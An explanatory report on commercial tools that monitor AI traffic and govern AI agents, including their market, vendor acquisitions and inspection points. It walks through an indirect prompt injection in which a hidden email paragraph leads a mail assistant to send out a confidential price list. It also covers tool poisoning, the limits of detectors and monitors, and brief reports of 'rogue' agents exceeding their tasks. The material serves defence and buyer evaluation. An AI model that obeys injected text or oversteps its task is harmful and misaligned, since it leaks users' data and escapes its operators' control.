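# Commercial tools for monitoring AI traffic and governing AI agents, and how well their guardrails catch prompt injection

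## How prompt injection works and where a security product can intervene

Companies buy AI security products to monitor what their staff and software send to AI models, to limit what AI agents may do, and to stop attacks on those agents. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, which are functions such as reading mail, browsing the web or running code. Much of the market exists because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text in a model's input to make the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for generative AI, as the software company Red Hat noted in *Beyond guardrails* (2026).

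Tools make the attack serious because they let a model carry out steps that it could otherwise only suggest to the user, who becomes "its hands", as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The application that contains the model connects to an MCP server, which offers tools and data. By July 2026 developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Model Context Protocol specification treats tools as equivalent to arbitrary code execution and requires the user's consent before a tool runs, but it states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Consent therefore has to be enforced by whoever builds the application, or by a product that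 the company using the application adds around it.

### An assistant that reads mail

Take an assistant with access to an employee's mailbox and her company's files. She asks it to summarise an email from a supplier. The sender has added a paragraph, hidden from her view, that tells any AI assistant reading the message to send the company's confidential price list to an outside address. If the attack works, events run like this:

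1. The software around the model assembles one long text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools, and the employee's request.
2. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request to open the email.
3. The software runs the call and adds the whole email, hidden paragraph included, to the text that the model processes next.
4. The model produces a tool call that fetches the price list, where it should have written a summary.
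5. The model produces another call, which sends the price list to the attacker.
6. The model writes an ordinary summary, and the employee reads it.

The attacker never logged in to anything. The attack required only what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls resource control, which is the ability to change something that the model will take in while it works. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of attack to the research literature and already considered mail assistants. An attacker can send the text to the victim, as here, or leave it on a web page for a search to retrieve. The paper also describes injections with aims other than theft, such as making an assistant give a false summary or spreading by having it mail the same text to other people.

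### Why the model has no dependable boundary

Current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions and the material for the task, such as an email, in a single input, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). The model then predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it. This makes prompt injection possible because nothing in that procedure restricts the model to following instructions from one part of the text.

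*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness in older telephone networks, which carried their control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch, until phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. The essay also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form.

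In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because the remedy does not carry over. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave marked slots for data that the database engine never interprets as a command. A language model has no such slots. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges. He thinks there may never be a complete fix, and that the sensible aim is to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

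Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each part of the input in role tags, which label it as system instructions, the user's words or tool output. They also train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to recognise each tag from the model's internal activity. When they then labelled real user messages as tool output, the probes still classified the messages mainly as user text. The model largely treats text that sounds like the user as the user's, whatever its label. The probes covered four models of moderate size, so the finding may not carry over in full to the largest ones, but it explains why a model can treat an email as having the user's authority.

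Future models may be able to separate instructions from data. Red Hat describes a research technique called ASIDE, which changes the numerical representation of every data token to mark which text is data for the model. It requires extra training, and Red Hat calls it promising but imperfect.

Companies put protection outside the model. A guardrail is a layer that checks a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block or alter them. Its detector is the part that judges whether content contains an attack. The detector is usually another AI model, so Red Hat asks why an attacker who can trick the first model could not also trick the second.

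### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The attack on the mail assistant is an indirect prompt injection, because it arrives in content that the agent reads. CAISI calls this agent hijacking when it causes an agent to take harmful actions. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to reveal its system prompt.

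Jailbreaking is when a user tries to get output that the model's developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from prompt injection by whose intentions the attacker defeats. A jailbreaker defeats the developer's intentions, usually harming the public, while an injector defeats the user's, for example by leaking her files or using her mailbox to send messages she did not write.

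People have confused "jailbreaking" with "prompt injection" for years. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01*, its entry on prompt injection, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, and Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people kept using one term when they meant the other. The difference matters to a buyer because a detector that is good at recognising one may be poor at recognising the other. Jailbreaks tend to be attempts to get something objectionable, whereas the hidden paragraph in the supplier's email is an instruction to send a file to an address, which is ordinary office work. Microsoft's Prompt Shields detector has two categories: "user prompt attacks", which are attempts to bypass the system prompt or the model's safety training, and "document attacks", which are hidden in emails, web pages and other third-party content.

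### Where a product can stand

A company can install a product on its network, on its employees' devices or at a gateway in front of the model.

On the network, the product inspects traffic between the company's machines and the AI service. That traffic is encrypted, so the product must first decrypt it, which is called TLS inspection. According to Microsoft's *Verify Global Secure Access Readiness for AI Workloads*, all of the company's network controls for AI depend on this step and on routing the traffic through Microsoft's service. Microsoft's setup guide also has the administrator install a client program on users' devices. The inspection engine also needs what Microsoft calls conversation schemes, which specify where prompts and responses begin and end in each known AI provider's traffic. The product can then observe the employee's request and the summary that comes back, but whether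 it can observe the email depends on where the assistant runs. If the assistant runs on her laptop and calls a model over the internet, it sends the email's text across the network as part of the prompt. If the assistant and the mailbox are both in a provider's cloud, the email may never cross the company's network.

The endpoint is the laptop or other device on which an agent runs. A local agent has its user's privileges, as Microsoft warns in its instructions for Defender for Endpoint, so it can read the user's files and run commands. According to Microsoft, Defender inspects the user's prompt, the agent's tool calls before they run and the responses to them, and an administrator can set it to block or only record. For a mail assistant on the laptop, these checks cover both the hidden paragraph and the attempt to send the price list. A product on the device cannot inspect these steps when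 the assistant runs in someone else's cloud.

A gateway is a server that AI requests or tool calls must pass through, so that a company can log and filter them. TrueFoundry, which sells one, offers checks before and after each model call and each MCP tool call. Even a gateway that handles only the model's traffic can check the email, because the software sends the tool's result to the model as part of the next prompt. It can also check the model's response, which contains the request to send the price list. It cannot detect whether the mail system then carried out the request, and it cannot monitor an agent that someone has connected to a model by another route.

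Wherever the product is installed, how well it works depends a good deal on which steps of the agent's work it checks. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for its open guardrail software, lists checks on user input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and their results, and the final output. According to NVIDIA, input and output checks are the most common. These are the two least useful checks for the mail assistant, because the employee's request and the summary she received were both harmless.

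An attack first becomes visible in the content a tool returns. A check at this point can read the full text of the email, including text hidden from the employee, and remove the attack before the model processes it. But the detector has to recognise the attack from its wording, and a supplier's email may contain legitimate requests to send a document. Buyers also have to make sure the check is on. Microsoft offers four intervention points in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two for tools were still in preview when Microsoft wrote the documentation. An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If an administrator sets the agent's guardrail to cover only input and output, it does not scan tool calls or tool responses.

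The proposed tool call is the last point at which a product can intervene before harm occurs. The product can inspect the tool's name and arguments, such as a command to send mail with a particular attachment to a particular address. Microsoft (2026) compares an agent's abilities to code execution, since anyone who can influence the agent's plan can indirectly trigger whatever its tools can do. A check on the call, such as a rule about outside recipients, can stop the price list from leaving even if every detector missed the hidden paragraph. However, the call does not include the reason for it. The same call would be correct if the employee had asked for it, so a product also needs her request to judge whether the call fits her wishes.

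The final output no longer contains the price list. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a paper on a public attack competition, stresses that users tend to see only an agent's last response, and that an attack can leave no trace there. Output checks are more useful when the answer itself causes the harm, as with a jailbreak or a chatbot that reveals private data.

### How testers measure protection

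Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless content it flags. A detector that flags 45 of 50 malicious emails and 20 of 1,000 ordinary ones has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent. Either figure means little without the other, since a detector that flagged every email would have perfect recall.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts or tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal. CAISI's tests pair a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data, and count a success when the agent completes the malicious task. This rate measures the agent and any protection around it together, whereas recall measures the detector alone. An attack that the detector misses still fails if the model ignores it.

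A success rate should also be reported with the number of tries, because models can respond differently each time and an attack that fails once may work later. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 2 percent per try, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries are seldom independent, but the risk over a week of incoming mail can still be far higher than the rate per attempt suggests.

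A fixed test set is a list of attacks that testers write in advance and do not change in response to the defence. Such lists take little effort to run and make products easy to compare. Nasr and colleagues object that researchers keep reusing prompts that worked against earlier models, so the results show only that a defence stops attacks already in circulation. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defence or the agent responds. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes real adversaries as people who tailor their techniques to a particular target.

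How well an attacker can adapt depends on their access to the model and the feedback they get. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the model's full internal workings, attackers who can query it and see its numerical scores, and attackers who see only its final output. The sender of the supplier's email may have less information than any of these, learning only whether the price list arrived, unless they can buy the same assistant and practise on a private copy. Attempts against the company's own assistant can be recorded. David C advises companies to log tool calls and the model's full input and output, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and a run of failed calls may expose it early.

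## The market: what is sold, who sells it and why companies buy

Dozens of companies sell checks of this kind, some as standalone tools and some as part of large security suites. The Agent Security Index, a website that catalogues tools for securing AI agents, listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026, 42 of them open source. It sorts them into six types.

### What each type of product does

Guardrails, the filters around a model, account for 17 entries. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer one as a cloud service, and NVIDIA's is open source.

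Another 17 entries are MCP gateways and scanners. The gateways control which MCP tools an agent can reach, so a company could let the assistant read mail but not send it. The scanners check MCP servers and agent skills, which are add-ons that equip an agent for a particular job. They look for flaws such as tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description.

Runtime monitoring is the largest type, with 23 entries. These products find the agents in a company, watch what they do and enforce rules on them. The entries in the Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* vary widely. Deckard, a free scanner from the company Arthur, finds and reports agents but changes nothing. HOL Guard pauses a coding agent before a risky step, such as running a shell command, so the developer can approve or block it. Its maker warns that it does not fully prevent prompt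 injection. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts its access to files, the network and passwords.

Sixteen entries are identity products, which give each agent its own account and permissions so that it doesn't have to use an employee's. The mail assistant could then open the mailbox but not the folder with the price list. Another 16 are for red-team testing, which means attacking one's own models and agents to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The testing doesn't block attacks, and the customer still has to fix the weaknesses it finds. The remaining 13 are audit tools, which record an agent's steps. After the price list had been sent, these records would help an investigator find the call that sent it.

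These types overlap, so a count by type depends partly on who classifies the products. For example, Check Point's guardrail product has an optional tier that discovers agents, and the index lists Fortinet's AI gateway under guardrails.

The index is a good guide to which products exist, what their makers say they do and who owns them. Its editors check each product's description against the vendor's own site, but this does not confirm how well the product works. Each entry is also labelled "Lab: pending", which suggests that the editors have yet to publish tests of their own. The total of 102 products does not show how many customers each one has or whether anyone still works on it. It includes LLM Guard, whose developers stopped maintaining it in July 2026, and Vigil, whose code last changed in January 2024.

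### How much companies spend

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises buyers and sellers of technology, forecast in August that the market for securing AI would grow 68.7 percent, from an estimated $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $4.8 billion in 2027. It expects the market to reach almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

| Segment | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
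| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Gartner reports a wave of startups in application security, which protects the AI software a company builds or runs, and in usage control, which governs what its staff do with AI tools. It expects established vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, because those products often extend systems customers already have.

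Gartner's estimates warrant caution because the announcement gives no method and doesn't break down the "other" category, which makes up almost half of the total. Gartner analyst Shailendra Upadhyay expects adoption to speed up as runtime protection and gateways "become more reliable", but he offers no evidence that they will. If detectors keep failing against determined attackers, companies might spend less on them, or they might spend more to use several layers at once.

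### Guardian agents

Gartner also coined the term "guardian agents" for AI systems that oversee other AI systems. Its *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) describes three uses. Reviewers check AI output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do, so that a person or another AI can follow up. Protectors change or block an agent's actions and permissions while it works. With the mail assistant, a reviewer would probably pass the harmless summary, a monitor might flag that the assistant fetched the price list, and a protector could stop the message that sent the list out.

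Guardian agents overlap heavily with runtime monitoring, but in Gartner's description the overseer is itself AI and may act with some independence, so it also has to be secured. IT Brew reported that Avivah Litan and other Gartner analysts warned that these agents could introduce their own errors and vulnerabilities. The analysts want companies to monitor guardian agents in real time and keep logs of them that nobody can alter. Red Hat's question about detectors also applies here, since a guardian agent that reads the same email as the agent it supervises also reads the same hidden paragraph.

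Companies spend little on guardian agents so far. According to IT Brew, Gartner puts it at under 1 percent of what companies spend on AI agents, and expects 5 to 7 percent by 2028. In 2025, Gartner forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15 percent of the market for AI agents by 2030. In its May 2025 poll of 147 technology executives, only 24 percent had deployed a few agents, and another 4 percent had more than a dozen. Gartner, which named the category, has since made a bolder forecast that by 2029 guardian agents will let over 70 percent of companies drop about half of the older systems that protect their agents.

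### How large vendors bought the specialists

Of the 102 tools in the index, 28 belong to a company that has been acquired or has a parent. Most early purchases were of firms that test AI models or filter their traffic. Cisco, a networking company, completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence on 24 September 2024, having announced it in *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). In April 2025 Palo Alto Networks (2025), one of the largest security vendors, agreed to buy Protect AI, whose software finds and counters security risks in AI models and applications. It completed the purchase on 22 July for $634.5 million, nearly all in cash, according to its annual report (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

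Several deals followed that September. Check Point (2025) announced on the 16th that it would buy Lakera, the maker of a widely known guardrail. CrowdStrike, which protects laptops and servers, announced its purchase of Pangea the same day, according to SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera*. F5, whose equipment manages traffic to web applications, bought CalypsoAI for $180 million, according to Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition*. CalypsoAI, also a guardrail maker, had raised a little over $40 million from investors. Cato Networks had already bought Aim, SentinelOne had bought Prompt Security and Tenable had bought Apex.

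Press estimates of these prices can be far off. Calcalist published its estimate in the headline *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*, but Check Point (2026) later reported paying about $190 million in net cash. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since net cash usually excludes the cash the acquired company held and can exclude payment in shares.

In 2026 the buyers turned to companies that identify agents and control their access. Check Point announced in February that it was buying Cyata, which finds agents on employees' devices and in online services. In May Cisco said it intended to buy Astrix, which secures "non-human identities" (the keys, tokens and accounts that software uses to log in). Cisco gave no price, but Security Boulevard's *Cisco Fortifies AI Defenses with Acquisition of Astrix Security* (2026) repeated a press figure of about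 $400 million, above an earlier estimate of $250 million to $350 million. At the end of May Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey, which makes an AI gateway.

The identity deals then grew. In June, SailPoint bought Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). In July, the data-security firm Cyera agreed to pay about $1 billion for Oasis Security, roughly $700 million of it in cash. Dina (2026), in *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents*, called it the biggest deal yet in agent security. Cyera's software identifies a company's sensitive data, and Oasis governs the accounts that agents use to reach it. In August, the firewall maker Fortinet acquired Virtue AI (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*).

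F5's second purchase helps explain the change of direction. On 3 December 2026 it announced it would buy Zenity for about $700 million, nearly four times what it had paid for CalypsoAI. According to Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, F5 sits in the path of the traffic and can block it, but doesn't know what each agent is supposed to be doing (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). He reasons that Zenity's software builds up that knowledge, but can enforce rules only as far as each agent platform allows.

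In the largest deal, CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Zscaler, a network-security company, for $43.9 billion in shares. One aim is a larger role in securing AI agents, according to Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*. But the price is about 15 times Gartner's figure for the whole AI security market in 2026, so most of it must be for Zscaler's ordinary business of controlling access to networks and applications. CrowdStrike has also moved to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, which would add AI monitoring and testing to its products.

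Investors keep funding new specialists. In the first days of September 2026, HiddenLayer announced $100 million in funding and Lasso Security $30 million, according to the Agent Security Index. AIR Security came out of stealth the same week with $50 million and what it calls a firewall for agents (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Gartner expects larger security companies to continue buying such startups.

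Products change name and owner between evaluations. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, and CalypsoAI's product is F5 AI Guardrails. Anyone who finds an old test of either has to check whether the new owner still sells the same detector. A company may also get a guardrail as part of a suite it bought for other reasons, without comparing it with a rival.

### Why companies buy

Most of the published evidence on why companies buy comes from sellers and analysts. Alspach (2026) drew on interviews with vendors' executives for *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026*, an article in a trade magazine whose readers resell such products. Even so, he found that many businesses were struggling with the fairly routine problem of not knowing how their own employees used AI.

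Shadow AI is the industry's term for AI tools and agents that people in an organisation use without its approval or knowledge. Sanjay Beri, chief executive of the security company Netskope, told Alspach that customers should identify unapproved or risky tools before adding controls that can intervene. Obsidian Security's pricing follows the same order: it lists a free plan for discovering unapproved AI, for up to 1,000 users, but publishes no price for the modules that govern agents and apply guardrails.

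Data leaks are a closely related worry, because an employee can paste a customer list into a chatbot that the company has never reviewed. An approved tool can also leak data by showing one department's files to another. Vendors tend to sell protection against leaks and injection together. SentinelOne's Prompt Security, for example, combines shadow AI discovery, data leak prevention and defence against injection and jailbreaks in a single platform.

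Companies also worry about agents that exceed their task even when no attacker is involved. Alspach reports that vendors responded in 2026 to a series of disclosures about "rogue" agents, and CrowdStrike added a switch to cut agents off. Cisco's chief technology officer, Tom Gillis, told him that security for agents has to move "from access control to action control", granting permission for a particular task instead of broad, lasting access. When Cisco announced the Astrix deal, it cited its own survey, in which only 24 percent of organisations could control agents' actions with guardrails and live monitoring. Cyera claims that non-human identities in large companies grew by nearly 500 percent in six months. Both companies sell products meant to address these problems, so the figures are better evidence of how they market those products than of how large the problems are.

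F5 cited prompt injection as its reason for buying Zenity. Anand gives the example of a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction that leads an agent to expose files and passwords. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access control and prompt injection.

Malicious attacks may nevertheless account for only a small share of unauthorised agent transactions. *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (Litan, Plummer and colleagues, 2026) predicts that through 2028 at least 80 percent of these transactions will come from internal violations of company policy, through oversharing of information, unacceptable use or misguided behaviour by the AI. This is compatible with Gartner's other prediction because that one concerns only how the successful attacks will work.

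The 80 percent figure is a forecast, and Gartner cautions that its research consists of opinions, not statements of fact. The figure also counts transactions rather than damage, and one stolen price list may do more harm than a hundred files sent to the wrong colleague. Companies would probably also misclassify some attacks. If an injected instruction makes an agent overshare a file and nobody finds the hidden text, the company will record the incident as misguided behaviour.

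But if the prediction is even roughly right, much of this market would exist without any attackers. Gartner's figures support this, with usage control and governance platforms together accounting for $708 million in 2026, against $508 million for application security. This matters for judging the products, because careless employees are much easier to stop than attackers. Someone who pastes a customer list into a chatbot is usually in a hurry and won't keep rewording it until the filter lets it through. A product can catch most of these mistakes, and keep its customers happy, with a detector that would fail against someone who kept trying.

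## How products find and inspect AI traffic

A product has to receive the text before it can stop even a careless mistake. Suppose the mail assistant runs on the employee's laptop, calls a model over the internet and opens her mailbox through a remote MCP server. A security product can capture part of her request, or of the steps that follow, in six places.

| Place | What the product receives | What it can do | Main costs |
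|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Prompts, uploads and the account in use, before encryption | Log, warn, redact, block | Can read private conversations on the same sites |
| Endpoint sensor | Programs, commands and files; prompts and tool calls from supported agents | Log, block, stop a program | Uses the laptop's processor; records much of the employee's work |
| Packet path | Destination, time and volume | Log, block the connection | Very little delay; reveals which services people use |
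| Decrypting proxy | Full text of requests and replies | Log, redact, block | Decryption and scanning take time; exposes private traffic too |
| AI or MCP gateway | Model requests, or tool calls and their results | Log, redact, block | Adds a stop to every call; handles mail and files in readable form |
| Model provider's hook | Conversation text, tool calls and their results | Log, allow or deny | The model waits for a verdict; the whole conversation goes to the security vendor |

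### On the laptop

If an employee uses an assistant in her browser, an extension can read the prompt while it is still in the text box. It can often tell which account she is using, so her employer can treat the company's ChatGPT account differently from her private one. It can also remove a customer's name before the prompt leaves the laptop. None of this requires decryption, and a check that runs on the laptop adds little delay. But an extension doesn't cover a desktop application or a coding agent in a terminal, so vendors usually combine several sensors. According to Converge Digest's *Palo Alto Networks Expands AI Security Stack*, Palo Alto Networks aims to control agents in browsers, on endpoints and in cloud services with Prisma AIRS, its suite of AI security products.

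An endpoint sensor records which programs start, which commands they run and which files they open. It can find an assistant that the company never approved, even when the laptop is on a home network. On its own, this record would show that the assistant opened the price list, but not what it had just read. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, announced in September 2026, is meant to supply this missing context by linking agents' instructions to their activity on the device. Alspach reports that the product can inspect prompts only within supported agents.

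Some coding agents make inspection easier. Anthropic's Claude Code has hooks, points where it pauses and passes its next step to another program. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Frontier* describes connecting these hooks to Prisma AIRS. By October 2026, another of the company's products, Cortex Agentic Endpoint Security, could inspect Claude Code's prompts, responses and MCP tool calls on developers' machines, according to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*.

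Zscaler also sells Endpoint AI Security, a product for devices. In November, Zscaler (2026) announced that it had added Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 to link evidence from different steps of an attack and show defenders where to interrupt it. Zscaler was still planning a limited preview of this feature and gave no figures for how well it works.

### In the packet path

The laptop encrypts the request before sending it, but network equipment that forwards it can still record its destination, time, and size. The equipment can usually also read the site's name, which the laptop sends unencrypted while setting up the connection. These details are enough to detect many unapproved AI services and unusually large uploads.

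Palo Alto Networks argues from its own firewall data that AI traffic is growing quickly. Its *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026) reports that monthly AI transactions grew twelvefold in six months and that some single sessions sent out hundreds of megabytes. The announcement also puts "MCP activity" at 41.4 percent in mid-2026, up from 11 percent in late 2025, but doesn't explain what these are percentages of.

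Broadcom, which owns the data-centre software VMware, looks for AI inside a company's own infrastructure. Umesh Mahajan, who runs its networking and security division, described the approach at Broadcom's VMware conference (Gayton, 2026, *Infrastructure software targets shadow AI in the packet path*). Because Broadcom's software is in the packet path, it can discover MCP servers, agents and models and flag unauthorised ones as shadow AI. Broadcom pairs this with AgentMinder, which gives agents signed identities and inspects the requests they send to other software.

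A firewall at the edge of the company's network would miss much of this internal traffic. Cisco, which sells firewalls, expects companies to run more models close to their own data, for reasons such as cost and privacy. An agent could then call an internal model, an internal MCP server and a database without sending anything to the internet. *Firewalling the AI Era* (Chuvakin, 2026) therefore argues for enforcement at many points inside the network, and Cisco sells products that do this.

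Chuvakin acknowledges limits on what a firewall can detect. If a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build (the automated process that turns code into working software), the agent may make hundreds of separate connections, and the network has no record that they belong to one task. At the level of addresses and ports, a connection that reads a code repository can look the same as one that rewrites it. Likewise, the assistant's ordinary request to the mail server could look the same as the one that sends the price list.

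### Proxies that decrypt

A product has to read the traffic to tell these apart. A decrypting proxy reads it by standing in for the AI service. The proxy gives the laptop a certificate in the service's name, which the laptop accepts because the company has set it to trust the proxy's certificates. The proxy then decrypts the request, inspects it and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service.

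*What It Takes to Secure Claude Cowork Across the AI Enterprise* (Mishra and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a finance analyst who uploads a forecast containing figures for an unannounced acquisition. She is allowed to use the AI tool, so a permissions check does not flag the upload. A product has to inspect the text of the forecast to find the problem.

Netskope's Agentic Broker applies the same method to MCP. According to Netskope's 2026 data sheet, it decodes MCP traffic through the company's proxy and extracts the name of the server, the client program (such as ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor), the tools and the requests made to them. It also logs events such as the start of a session or a tool's response. An administrator can block a server or a single kind of event, such as a tool call request, according to Netskope's *Configuring RTP Policies to Block Events*. Checking the traffic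 for sensitive data requires another licence, according to Netskope's *Agentic Broker*.

Netskope advertised control over "all MCP transactions whether sanctioned or unsanctioned" in a press release that Alspach quotes. The data sheet supports this claim only for traffic that passes through the proxy.

Microsoft sells a similar MCP firewall, which was still in preview in August 2026. It can block one tool on a server and leave the rest working, according to Entradiff's copy of the documentation, *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic* (2026). The documented rules apply to servers, tools, methods and protocol versions. A company could use them to stop the assistant from sending mail, but they would not examine the wording of the supplier's email.

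When the assistant runs on the laptop, a decrypting proxy can capture the whole attack. But it can also read passwords, medical messages and anything else the employee sends through it, unless the company exempts the relevant sites from decryption. The content may also go to the security vendor. The July edition of Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) says the vendor's firewalls forward content to its cloud for analysis. Until that month, each firewall sent all of this content through a single processor core, which limited how much it could submit.

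Delay also matters more for agents than for people. Netskope's Sanjay Beri told Alspach that controls have to work "in milliseconds". If a check takes 50 milliseconds and an agent makes 300 calls one after another, the checks add 15 seconds to the task.

### At a gateway

Developers can avoid the substitute certificate by sending requests directly to a gateway. The gateway is then the intended recipient, so it can read each request and forward it to the model provider. Netskope's AI Gateway inspects traffic for AI applications and models that a company runs privately, while the Agentic Broker covers public MCP servers.

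Palo Alto Networks built its Prisma AIRS AI Gateway on technology from Portkey. For each request, the gateway records the user, the project, the number of tokens, the delay and the cost. It also replaces the model provider's keys with limited credentials for each user or team. This is useful because the log can't show who authorised an action when people share keys. Palo Alto Networks claims a delay of under a millisecond for routing, which is only passing the request on, but its announcement gives no figure for the time it takes to inspect a prompt.

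An MCP gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, and later its result. API7's gateway scans the arguments before the call and the result afterwards. If the second scan finds a problem, the gateway withholds the result. This can keep the supplier's hidden paragraph from reaching the model, but the tool has already run, so withholding the result can't stop the price list from being sent out.

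API7's gateway doesn't scan the list of tools that a server provides when an agent connects. That list includes the tools' descriptions, so the gateway's scans would miss malicious instructions hidden there (tool poisoning). Palo Alto Networks (2025) says that Prisma AIRS checks tool descriptions as well as inputs and outputs.

In October 2026 the company added MCP Guardrails to its gateway. According to the Agent Security Index, the guardrails inspect traffic in both directions, block hidden instructions in tool inputs and redact sensitive data from outputs. The supplier's hidden paragraph would arrive in a tool's output, so a buyer worried about this kind of attack should confirm that Prisma AIRS also checks outputs for instructions, and test it with an email that contains hidden instructions.

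### Through the model provider's hook

A model provider can also send prompts directly to the customer's security vendor. Anthropic introduced this for Claude Enterprise customers in August 2026, and its *Inference hooks* (2026) lists Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler as vendors whose servers can receive the prompts. Two days later, *Strengthening Security of AI Coding* (Patel and Thellmann, 2026) announced that Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS also worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

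With Anthropic's hook, the employee's request goes to Anthropic, which sends the conversation to the vendor's server and waits for an "allow" or "deny" before running the model. Anthropic also sends each tool result for checking and, if the company has turned on a further setting, each tool call before it runs. The hook can therefore be used to check both the supplier's email and the attempt to send the price list, but Anthropic doesn't submit the model's final response for a verdict.

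Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Unified Data Protection for Claude* (2026) describes how the vendor's server inspects the text. The server looks for patterns such as card numbers, compares the text with the company's actual customer records, and uses classifiers to recognise, for example, a document about a merger. It also checks for prompt injection.

The documentation, Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, lists some important limits:

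- The vendor gets the text of attachments but no images, so a screenshot of the price list would pass without inspection.
- It doesn't receive the system prompt or the descriptions of tools, which rules out finding a poisoned description this way.
- It can't redact anything. If an employee pastes one customer's name into a long prompt, the only choices are to allow the prompt or reject it.
- The hook doesn't cover developers who use Anthropic's models through its API, or customers who reach them through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

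Anthropic sends the whole conversation with each new message. If a server checks all of it and rejects one message, it will also reject every later message until the employee removes the offending text.

The vendor's server has five seconds to answer by default. If it doesn't, Anthropic either blocks the request or lets it through uninspected, depending on the company's settings. Letting requests through keeps staff working during an outage, but without the hook's protection.

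The vendor receives the full conversation and may archive it, which creates a privacy risk. Anthropic also receives rejected prompts, even though they never reach the model. On claude.ai, the blocked message stays in the conversation under the usual retention rules. To keep its customer list from leaving its own systems, a company needs a check on the laptop or the network.

Other connections to providers work only after the fact, so they can find a leak but can't stop the prompt that caused it. Anthropic's Compliance API gives security vendors access to conversations, uploaded files and some agent sessions. Cloudflare's *Secure approved AI models and tools* describes similar connections to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which report on use and flag sensitive data without any traffic passing through Cloudflare.

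### Where inspection fails

Some applications accept only a certificate from their own maker and refuse to connect through a decrypting proxy. The company then has to block the application or exempt it from decryption. If it exempts the application, it can see only the destination and volume of the traffic.

Monitoring traffic to AI services won't reveal a model that runs on an employee's laptop, because the model sends them no traffic. Similarly, Microsoft's MCP firewall can't inspect MCP servers on the employee's own device or MCP traffic that doesn't use web connections. It also doesn't inspect MCP messages sent in a batch. An endpoint sensor may detect local models and MCP servers, but only if the company has installed one.

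Personal devices are even harder to monitor. If an employee photographs a document with her own phone and sends it to a chatbot over the mobile network, the company's sensors receive nothing. A provider's hook can help if she uses the company's Claude account, because Anthropic applies the hook on its own servers, so it works even on a private phone. It never covers her personal account.

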